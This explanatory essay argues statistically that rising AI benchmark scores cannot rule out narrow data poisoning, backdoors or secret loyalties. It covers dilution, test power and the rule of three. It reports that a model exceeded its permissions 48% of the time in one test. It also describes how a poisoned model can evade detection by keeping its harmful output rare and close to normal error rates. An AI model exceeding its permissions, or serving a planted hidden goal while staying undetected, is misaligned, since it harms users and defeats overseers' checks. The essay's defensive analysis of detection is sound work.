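# Why rising benchmark scores cannot rule out targeted manipulation of AI models

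## What capability trends measure and what targeted manipulation is

Targeted manipulation of an AI model is a deliberate change to its behaviour that affects only certain topics, people, users or conditions. A manipulated chatbot might praise one company's product, or write insecure code for one country's agencies, and handle everything else as well as before. Companies and researchers track AI progress largely through test scores, which have risen steeply for years. How strongly rising scores count as evidence against tampering depends on what the tests measure and on the kind of tampering.

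### Benchmarks, aggregate scores and trends

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Every model gets the same questions, so testers can compare models from different companies and years. An aggregate score is a model's average result over many questions or benchmarks. A capability trend is the change in aggregate scores from one model generation to the next.

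FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, has one of the steeper trends. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems in its hardest part, Tier 4, drawing on their own fields of research. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model works on each problem with a programming tool and submits a short program that returns its answer, scoring one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, according to henry's (2026) article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. By September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by OpenAI's own figure, which the company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds to 98%.

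The two percentages come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed another 7, which left 43, two of them public. Forty correct answers on the 41 private problems is 97.6%. The revision makes the percentages less comparable, but it changed or removed only 19 problems, too few to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, also from Epoch AI, is much broader, combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that took several of them, and a model ranks higher if it does well on the harder ones. One number can summarize so many benchmarks because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. For benchmarks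 from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68. Part of this correlation reflects general progress over time, since a model from 2019 will trail a model from 2025 on almost any test.

An index of this kind reflects changes that affect many tests at once and averages out changes that affect only a few. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. This reversal is visible only because Epoch AI computes a separate score for software engineering. That is a huge field with many benchmarks, and nobody computes a similar score for a particular medicine or politician.

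### Sabotage and subversion

The best-studied way to manipulate a model is data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change what the trained model does. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the public internet, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that almost anyone can write such text.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a phrase, as in Anthropic's example of a model that leaks sensitive data whenever an attacker's chosen phrase appears in the prompt. It can also be a circumstance. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical military drone that works normally until it encounters a certain visual marker on the battlefield, and then fails to engage the target.

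A secret loyalty is a planted, undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or group. It may or may not need a trigger. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes one version that starts to pursue its hidden goal on receiving a password and another that pursues it all the time. Banerjee and Aarne use the term more narrowly, for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf in many kinds of situations without any trigger. They judged that the models of the time could not do this but might soon be able to.

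Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks by what the attacker wants. Model sabotage lowers a model's performance by making it less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or more wasteful of computing power. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker, and includes political bias, backdoors, and secret loyalties. They hold that sabotage is fairly easy to catch with performance monitoring and capability benchmarks. This seems right for sabotage as they describe it, because it lowers what benchmarks measure.

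They also think one form of subversion is easy to catch, namely a systematic political slant such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators would repeatedly ask the model politically sensitive questions and read the answers, rather than rely on a capability benchmark. This works because the slant is broad and the evaluators have a fair idea of where to look for it.

Whether a benchmark detects an attack depends more on how much of the model's behavior it affects than on what the attacker wants. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* uses the example of a medical assistant that gives excellent advice on every medical condition except one. If the attacker only wanted to make the assistant worse, this is sabotage, but it would still hardly change the assistant's score on a general benchmark.

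### The inference from rising scores

In January 2026 a campaign named Poison Fountain set out to do broad damage. Its website reads, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." According to Futurism, a technology news site, website owners hide links to poisoned data in their pages so that the programs AI companies use to collect text from the web will pick it up. An unnamed insider told *The Register*, which first reported the story, that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs.

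Programmers argued over the campaign on the forum Hacker News, in atomic128's thread *Poison Fountain*. One posted a sample of the poisoned code. It gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, which is about 1,000 too high. It also subtracts a satellite's altitude from that radius instead of adding it, so the calculation has no solution and the program stops with an error. A model that learned to write code from enough of this would fail ordinary coding tests.

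Another user in the atomic128 thread was answering a different worry, that models were already getting worse because they train on text that other models wrote (the usual name for this is model collapse). The user pointed to new models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote better code than earlier ones. Against a claim of general decay that is a good reply. Nobody in the thread went on to conclude that the models were free of manipulation altogether, but the further step is easy to take without noticing. Written out, it runs:

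1. A manipulated model performs worse than it would have without the manipulation.
2. Worse performance shows in benchmark scores.
3. Benchmark scores keep rising.
4. So nobody has manipulated the models.

Rising benchmark scores are good evidence against broad damage. If poisoned data had impaired a new model's general abilities, the loss would probably show on many benchmarks at once, because benchmarks largely rank models alike. A severe loss would be hard to miss. The scores should therefore reassure anyone who fears that campaigns like Poison Fountain have already wrecked the leading models.

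Scores can rise despite a mild loss of capability, even a broad one. The first premise compares a manipulated model with the same model without the manipulation, while the third compares it with its predecessors. By henry's account, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on Tier 4, and Astra scored 97.6%. If sabotage had lowered Astra's score by five points, the trend would still have shown a gain of almost ten. Rising scores limit how much broad damage there can be, but they leave room for more damage when models are improving faster for other reasons.

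The second premise fails for narrow changes. A benchmark score reflects performance on the questions in the benchmark, and a manipulation confined to one topic may affect none of them. If the change is a backdoor, a benchmark can cover the right topic and still miss it because the trigger is absent. The scoring rule may also ignore the quality that has changed. In an example that involves no attacker, OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time. The same model solved 83% of FrontierMath's Tier 4, but FrontierMath awards points for correct answers and does not measure whether a model stays within its permissions.

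No single reading of "worse performance" makes both premises true of a narrow change. If it means a loss of general ability, the second premise is plausible but the first is false, because a model can slant its answers about one person without losing any general ability. If it includes any bad answer, the first premise is true but the second is false.

The same gap may exist earlier, when companies select training data. A third user in the atomic128 thread wrote that the big companies test how candidate training data affects model performance and look for the data that improves it most. If so, this testing should filter out broken code, but it would be much less likely to filter out a small batch of well-written pages that slant a single subject, because those pages would barely change measured performance.

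Some later poisoners aimed at single claims. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that Reddit users posted a made-up story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and that the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated it for a while. A search summary can draw on pages that the system fetches when the user asks, so the episode may not have involved training data. It is still a fair example of a narrow target, since the story was one false statement about one person and no mathematics or coding benchmark would detect it.

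### Describing a narrow change in numbers

Three quantities describe a narrow change well enough to reason about it. Suppose that somebody has altered a chatbot so that it plays down the side effects of a single medicine, and that one conversation in 10,000 concerns this medicine. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

- The target share, *w*, is the fraction of all questions or conversations that fall where the manipulation acts. Here *w* = 0.0001.
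- The ordinary rate, *b*, is how often the unmanipulated model gives the bad output within the target. No chatbot is perfect, and this one would have played down the side effects in 2% of conversations about the medicine anyway, so *b* = 0.02.
- The manipulated rate, *m*, is how often the manipulated model gives the bad output within the target. Say that it does so in 30% of these conversations, so *m* = 0.30.

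Out of a million conversations, about 100 concern the medicine. The unaltered chatbot gives a slanted answer in about 2 of these, and the altered one in about 30. That is a fifteenfold increase for people who take the medicine, but averaging over all million conversations shrinks the difference by the factor *w*.

The value of *w* depends on the set of questions. It is small across the chatbot's real conversations and zero on FrontierMath, where none of the problems is about the medicine. For a backdoor, *w* is the share of inputs that contain the trigger, and it will normally be zero on any test whose designers do not know the trigger.

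An attacker who wants to stay hidden can keep *w* small, *m* close to *b*, or both. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional case of both, set in 2028. In it, Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of an American coding model. The model then adds exploitable bugs to software, but only when it detects signs that the software is American, and no more often than would look normal for AI-written code. The company's researchers take nine months to find out. The normal rate helps hide the attack, because AI-written code has some vulnerabilities anyway and a single bug doesn't prove tampering.

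Whether a test can distinguish *m* from *b* depends partly on sampling error, the part of a result that comes from chance because a test uses a limited number of questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 19%, plus or minus 6 points, on the 48 private problems of the original Tier 4. The margin for the same model is only 3 points on the 290 private problems of the easier tiers.

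Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. If a tester asks the altered chatbot one question about the medicine and raises the alarm when the answer is slanted, the test has a power of 30%. A test made up only of mathematics questions has no power to detect this manipulation, however many questions it contains.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. One slanted answer about the medicine is 15 times as probable from the altered chatbot as from the unaltered one (0.30 divided by 0.02), so it is substantial evidence of tampering. A score of 97.6% on Tier 4 is equally probable from either, provided the alteration did not affect the chatbot's mathematical ability. The ratio is then 1, so the score should not change how strongly anyone suspects tampering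 with answers about the medicine.

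## How an average hides a change confined to a few questions

Unlike FrontierMath, a benchmark that covers many subjects may well include a few questions that fall within the target. The score then drops, but whether anyone could notice depends on how large the drop is compared with everything else that moves the score.

### The size of the drop

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions on many subjects, and 10 of them fall in the target, so the target share *w* is 0.001. A bad output on a benchmark is a wrong answer. Before the manipulation, the model gets 20% of the target questions wrong (*b* = 0.2), and afterwards it gets 80% wrong (*m* = 0.8). It gets 20% of the other questions wrong both before and after. These figures are hypothetical, and they make the manipulation somewhat easier to detect than a real one, since an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would settle for a smaller change.

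If *a* is the share of correct answers outside the target, the score is (1 − *w*)*a* + *w*(1 − *b*) before the manipulation and (1 − *w*)*a* + *w*(1 − *m*) after it. The first terms cancel, so the score falls by

*w*(*m* − *b*) = 0.001 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.0006,

or 0.06 percentage points, from 80% to 79.94%. Counted in questions, the model now gets about 2 of the 10 target questions right instead of 8, and 6 lost answers out of 10,000 make 0.06%.

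Companies that run experiments on their websites call this problem treatment effect dilution. A new feature may affect only some of the users in an experiment. The rest contribute exactly zero to the measured effect, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) puts it, and so make it smaller.

### How many questions it takes to see it

Chance variation in benchmark scores can hide a small drop. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of this variation. For right-or-wrong questions it is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. A score of 80% on 10,000 questions has a standard error of 0.4 points, nearly seven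 times the drop.

Comparing two models makes the manipulation harder to detect, because both scores contain chance error. If each score has a standard error of 0.4 points, the standard error of the difference is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57 points. A test at the conventional two-sided 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between models that don't really differ. Its power to detect the manipulation is about 5.1%, so it flags a difference almost exactly as often with the manipulation as without it.

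Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. When the two models answer separate sets of questions, it comes to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*V*₁ + *V*₂) / *δ*²

for each model. Here *δ* is the true difference between the models, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the variances of a single answer, *s*(1 − *s*) for each model. The 1.96 holds false alarms to 5% and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Both variances are about 0.16 in the example and *δ* is 0.0006, so each model must answer about 7 million questions.

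If the tester asks only target questions, *δ* is 0.6. The variances are still 0.16 each (0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2), so the formula gives 7 questions per model.

That 7 is too low. The formula assumes that chance errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is a good approximation for thousands of answers but a poor one for seven. A score on seven questions can take only eight values. The unmanipulated model has a 21% chance of getting all seven right, which would make the estimated standard error zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which error bars based on the normal distribution were usually too narrow for small tests. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

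Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation by counting the possible outcomes, has a power of only about 45% with 7 questions per model, but 81% with 12. A cautious tester might therefore ask 12 to 15, which is still far fewer than 7 million.

### Why the penalty is the square

By the simple formula, testing on the whole benchmark takes 1/*w*², or a million, times as many questions as testing on the target alone. One factor of 1/*w* arises because only one question in 1,000, on average, falls in the target. The other arises because the remaining 999 add noise. Of the 7 million questions, about 7,000 fall in the target, a thousand times as many as the tester would need if the rest were excluded.

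| Target share *w* | Drop in score (points) | Questions needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 7 |
| 10% | 6 | 770 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 71,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 7 million |
| 0.01% | 0.006 | 700 million |

The ratio isn't always exactly 1/*w*², because it also depends on how the variance of an answer inside the target compares with the variance outside. This changes the ratio by a modest factor, but the ratio still scales with 1/*w*².

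Medical statisticians found the same squared relationship in trials of cancer drugs that work only in patients whose tumours carry a certain marker. A trial that admits everyone needs about 1/γ² times as many patients as one that admits only those with the marker, where γ is the share of patients who have it. Simon (2013) gives this result in *Drug-Diagnostics Co-Development in Oncology*, but mistakenly swaps the two trials. Wang, Fotenos and colleagues (2022) at the US Food and Drug Administration calculated, in *Theranostics approach in drug development*, how many fewer patients a trial needs if it tests only those with the marker. The reduction is about 75% when half of all patients have the marker and 19% when nine in ten do. In the benchmark example, the reduction is 99.9999%.

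*Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* points out that a medical trial that tests only the target group enrols fewer patients but has to screen more people to find them. Somebody who wanted 12 target questions from a general pool would likewise have to sort through about 12,000. AI testers can more easily write the 12 questions themselves, but only if they know what the target is.

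### Benchmarks with no target questions

All of this assumes that the benchmark includes some questions in the target. If it includes none, as with FrontierMath in the medicine example, the drop is zero at any sample size.

Gaps like this are common. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index is primarily in English, and the company tests multilingual performance separately. A manipulation that affected only conversations in Polish would probably not change the index score. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, draws all 500 tasks from 12 repositories of Python code, so it couldn't detect a model that writes insecure code only in Java.

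Giving some questions more weight doesn't make up for missing ones either. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied what happens when an evaluator takes 40 SWE-bench tasks from a single repository. Nine of the 12 repositories have too few tasks to be eligible, so their tasks can never appear in the sample. Qiu notes that no weighting can therefore turn such a sample into an unbiased estimate of the score on all 500 tasks.

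### The missing twin

Suppose the benchmark is large enough to measure every score exactly, and this year's model scores 5 points higher than last year's. Without the manipulation the gain would have been 5.06 points, but nobody could tell that from the trend. Last year's model is a poor comparison because it had different training data and probably a different size and training method. To isolate the effect of the manipulation, a tester would have to compare this year's model with one trained in the same way but without the manipulation.

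Predicting the twin's score instead would require accuracy to within a few hundredths of a point, and ordinary training choices move scores by far more. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. With equal computing power for training, the newer models scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gap vanished when the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, so most of it apparently came from how much the newer models had already practised such tasks.

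Near-copies of test questions in training data have a similar effect. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one reworded equivalent of every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP. In their experiments, training on such near-copies raised benchmark scores by up to 22 points, about 370 times the drop in the example. It also raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark, though usually not on related benchmarks. Outsiders who don't know a model's training data can't subtract such effects from its scores.

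A rising score is very weak evidence against this manipulation. Suppose gains between generations follow a bell curve, with an average of 5 points for unmanipulated models and a standard deviation of 2 points. The probability that the score rises is then 99.38% for an unmanipulated model and 99.32% for the manipulated model, whose average gain is 4.94 points, so the likelihood ratio is 1.0006. Someone who thought this manipulation had a 10% chance should lower that estimate only to 9.995% after learning that the score had risen. A disappointing result would be little more informative, since a gain of only 3 points is just 3% more probable from the manipulated model.

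Building the twin is possible in principle but requires a second training run. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues considered retraining all their models on the same data but dismissed the idea as infeasible and too expensive. A company could retrain a single model of its own, at least a small one, if it knew which data to leave out.

Even then the twin might not match, because training involves random choices. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models that differed only in the random seed behind those choices. On one question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than random variation in their answers would explain, but on another, HellaSwag, fewer did. So a small gap between a model and its twin wouldn't by itself prove tampering.

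Replaying only part of the training is cheaper. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay another company to train a model. The company commits to a record of the training, and a committee then repeats randomly chosen stretches to check that the results match, allowing for small numerical differences between computers. This can expose a company that departs from the agreed procedure, but not poison in the agreed training data, because an honest replay would train the model on the same poison.

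### Larger benchmarks and paired comparison

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces sampling error, but slowly, since halving the error takes four times as many questions. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a difference of 3 points. Detecting a difference of 0.06 points under the same assumptions would take 2,500 times as many, about 2.4 million.

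Writing millions of distinct questions would be hard, and generating variants of existing ones is a poor substitute. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on problems generated from templates, which change the names and numbers but not the underlying problem. The standard deviation of the model's score across draws was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from only 10 templates. A model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others, so extra variants add little information.

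The standard correction for such groups divides the number of questions by 1 + (*V* − 1)*ρ*, where *V* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a template are. Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74. If somebody expanded the 10,000-question benchmark to 7 million by writing 700 variants of each question, and the results were as alike as Qiu's, the 7 million questions would be equivalent to only about 13,500 independent ones. Reading-comprehension tests with several questions on the same passage have this problem too. Miller found that the correct standard error on one such test, DROP, was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

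It is better to give both models the same questions. A question that is hard for one is probably hard for the other, so the effect of chance in choosing the questions partly cancels out. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that a question both models get right, or both get wrong, carries no information about which is better, so only the questions that exactly one model gets right matter. If *d* is the share of such questions and *δ* is the difference in the models' accuracy, the variance of the difference per question is *d* − *δ*². Pairing therefore helps most when the models almost always agree.

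A perfect twin would give the same answers as the manipulated model on every question outside the target. If the manipulation only turned right answers into wrong ones, the two models would disagree on 6 questions in 10,000, and the number of questions needed to detect it would fall from 7 million to about 13,000. That number would grow in proportion to 1/*w* instead of 1/*w*², where *w* is the target's share of the questions, because questions outside the target would no longer add noise.

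But real models usually choose their words partly at random, so even two identical models may answer the same question differently. Wang compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is typically about as large as the standard error of one model alone, so pairing only halves the 7 million. Averaging many answers to each question removes more of the randomness. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging cannot remove the chance variation that comes from which questions the benchmark contains.

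In routine testing, the closest thing to a model's twin is a compressed copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Companies often make such copies and want to know whether they still work as well. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) calculated that if the original and the copy disagree on 5% to 10% of questions, the smallest difference that 500 paired questions can detect is 2.8 to 4 points. They also found that rewording the instructions around the questions moved scores by 2 to 10 points, so a tester has to keep the wording fixed.

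Testing a new model and its predecessor on the same questions would not reveal a small drop caused by manipulation. If the new model is 5 points better than the old one, the two must disagree on at least 5% of the questions. On 10,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is then at least 0.2 points, still more than three times the drop. A larger paired test would measure the gain very precisely, but without an unmanipulated version of the new model, nobody would know how large the gain should have been.

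The individual answers are more useful than their average. Suppose the new model fails 200 questions that its predecessor answered correctly, and six of them concern the same medicine. Those six make no visible difference to the average, but someone who sorted the failures by topic could notice them.

### Scores by topic and more benchmarks

Separate scores for each topic do this sorting in advance. If one of them covered exactly the ten target questions, the expected drop would be 60 points, and comparing just ten answers from each model would detect it with a probability of about 64%. Such a score would provide by far the largest gain available from an existing benchmark, because no other questions would dilute the drop.

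Topics rarely match the target so well. Suppose the benchmark reports a score for medicine, based on 500 questions that include the ten in the target. The target makes up 2% of these questions (*w* = 0.02), so the medicine score drops by 1.2 points. That is 20 times the drop in the overall score, but the power to detect it is still only about 8%. Reaching 80% power would take more than 17,000 medical questions per model.

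Benchmarks often have few questions on narrower topics. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 questions in its main test set, or about 26 per language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of the questions, their scores in one language must differ by 34 points before the test can reliably separate them at a strict 1% significance level, so its developers don't rank systems by language. Bowyer and colleagues point out that FrontierMath originally divided about 300 problems into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Repeating the same few problems a hundred times each would show how the model handles them, but not how it handles the rest of the topic.

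Testers can also write enough questions about a suspected weakness to measure it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared model outputs on 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs that differed in a single concept, such as the Spanish language. It reported 52 biases of between 1.5 and 6 points, although the 95% interval included zero for 17 of them. The method doesn't need a second model for comparison, because it compares one model's outputs on matched inputs, but it does need a list of concepts to try, typically 30 to 190 per model. With so many tests, some will show a bias by chance unless the tester corrects for it.

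The remaining suggestion is to run more benchmarks. This helps if a new benchmark includes target questions, because it raises *w* above zero. But most new benchmarks largely measure what the old ones already measured. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field, not much higher than across fields. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* split the scores into independent components. One large component reflected general capability. A second, roughly being good at carrying out tasks independently but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics, was borderline significant. The rest were no larger than random noise would produce. A change in ten questions of one benchmark would be far too small to appear as its own component.

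Scores on many benchmarks can serve as a rough substitute for an unmanipulated copy of the model to compare against. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that gives the expected score of a model with a given overall capability. A model that falls far below the curve on one benchmark should be investigated. Models also deviate from these curves for innocent reasons, so the method is best suited to manipulation that affects a large part of some benchmark, and it works only if somebody examines the benchmarks one by one. In a plain average of 41 benchmarks, a 60-point drop on one devoted entirely to the manipulation's target would lower the result by about 1.5 points, and a model that gained 5 points on every other benchmark would still set a new record.

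## What a clean test result can show about a rare harm

Many safety tests count bad outputs instead of averaging scores. Testers send a model a few hundred prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, such as instructions for making a weapon, and count how many it gives. If there are none, the result is clean. Counting avoids part of the problem with averages, because harmless answers on other topics don't add noise to the count. But a model that rarely gives harmful answers can still pass such a test by luck.

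### The rule of three

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, independently on each prompt. The probability of a clean result on *n* prompts is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. It reaches 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were any higher than this, fewer than 5% of tests of this size would come out clean. Statisticians call 3/*n* the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

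The medical researchers James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized this "rule of three" in their 1983 article "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" In one of their examples, also discussed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), 167 patients received a contrast agent (a substance that makes organs easier to see on a scan) and none had a bad reaction. The upper limit on the rate of bad reactions was therefore 3/167, or 1.8%. The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

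Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in any series had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the rate of these harms ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. They warned that a higher limit in a small series means surgeons know less about the operation, not that it is more dangerous.

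The upper limit is therefore a poor estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors* argues that people who use the limit as their estimate out of caution can make worse decisions, and that they should combine the clean result with what they already know.

The same arithmetic applies to AI models. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a clean result on all of them puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers at 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 1,000 would pass this test 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

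The upper limit on the harm rate for a single topic depends only on the prompts about that topic. Drug-safety researchers likewise calculate separate limits for age groups. If ten of the 520 prompts were about one medicine, the upper limit for answers about that medicine would be 26%.

### How far a clean result should shift a belief

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to combine a clean result with earlier beliefs. The calculation compares a dangerous model, which gives harmful answers at rate *p*, with an acceptable one, which gives them at a lower rate *rp*. Kaur usually sets *r* to 0.5, so that the acceptable model is half as harmful. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

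Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*(1 − *r*)).

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is dangerous by Λ gives the new odds.

When a harm is common, a clean result is strong evidence that a model is safe. If a dangerous model causes the harm on 1% of prompts and a safer one on 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.07. Someone who thought the two models equally likely should lower the chance that the tested model is the dangerous one from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance falls only to about 44%.

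Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of prompts that a test needs. These are Kaur's results for *r* = 0.5, along with the number that keeps a dangerous model from passing more than 5% of the time:

| What a clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Let a dangerous model pass at most 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
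| Cut the odds of danger tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds of danger a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench is large enough to meet the first three standards at a harm rate of 1%. Kaur stresses this because some critics have concluded that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. A company that tests for a fairly common harm can justify a stronger claim than companies usually make.

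For rare harms the required numbers soon become impractical. With a ceiling of *N* prompts, no clean result can lower the odds to a fraction *τ* of what they were if the harm rate is below about

*p*ₘᵢₙ = −ln *τ* / [*N*(1 − *r*)].

Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts. With that many, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that a harm is present if the harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. To reduce the odds a hundredfold, the harm's rate must be at least about 9 in 100,000. Kaur does not say that any particular danger falls below these rates, since nobody has good estimates of how often such dangers occur. For a danger that might, Kaur recommends relying on evidence other than benchmarks.

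This boundary depends on testers' choices as well as mathematics. A large company could probably afford to collect more than 100,000 short answers, though it would struggle to write that many independent prompts. A stricter scoring rule can also move a harm across the boundary, because counting borderline answers as harmful raises the measured rate.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on the stakes. If releasing a dangerous model would be *L* times as bad as delaying a safe one, Kaur's rule is to release the model once the odds of danger are no higher than 1/*L*. With *L* = 100 and even odds at the start, a clean result has to cut the odds a hundredfold. Someone who initially puts the chance of danger at 1% needs hardly any evidence under the same rule, so a dispute about whether a test was large enough may really be about how likely manipulation was before the test.

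### A clean result against one failure

A single harmful answer is sometimes much stronger evidence than a clean result, and sometimes weaker. Kaur compares the two for a test of 520 prompts, again with an acceptable model that is half as harmful as the dangerous one. Expressed as changes in the odds of danger, the results are:

| Dangerous model's harm rate | Clean result | Exactly one harmful answer |
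|---|---|---|
| 1% | divides the odds by 14 | divides the odds by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | divides by 3.7 | divides by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | divides by 1.3 | multiplies by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | divides by 1.03 | multiplies by 1.95 |
| 0.001% | divides by 1.003 | multiplies by 2 |

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)], which is 0.13% for this test. The clean result is stronger only above that rate. A larger test lowers the rate, to about 7 in a million with 100,000 prompts.

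Kaur's statement that a clean result outweighs one failure when the harm rate is 1% is correct but easy to misread, because both results point towards safety. In 520 answers, the dangerous model should give about five harmful ones and the acceptable model between two and three, so a single failure is fewer than expected from either. One failure counts against the model only when the dangerous model's harm rate is below about 0.27%.

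Whether a model can give harmful answers at all is a different question from how often it gives them. One failure that testers can reproduce is nearly conclusive evidence that it can, but a clean result is very little evidence that it can't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. This is consistent with the rule of three, which puts an upper limit on how often a model fails on prompts like those in the test, but not on what it would do with a very different prompt, such as one that contains a backdoor's trigger.

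### The power of eight test suites

Companies often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one. Showing this takes more prompts than showing that harms are below some limit. Kaur simulated such comparisons for eight test suites, with an old model that gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a new one that gave them to 0.5%, and checked whether a one-sided test at the 5% level detected the improvement.

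No suite reached the usual target of 80% power. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had 18.7%, and AdvBench had 22.6%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. When the old model's harm rate was 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

These figures rest on assumed harm rates, which Kaur drew from sparse published estimates. Kaur used only the sizes of the suites, which also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. The figures show what a test of a given size could detect at a given harm rate, and they don't rank the suites by quality.

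A suite too small for this comparison can still give useful clean results. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts would pass at most 5% of the time.

### Better prompts instead of more prompts

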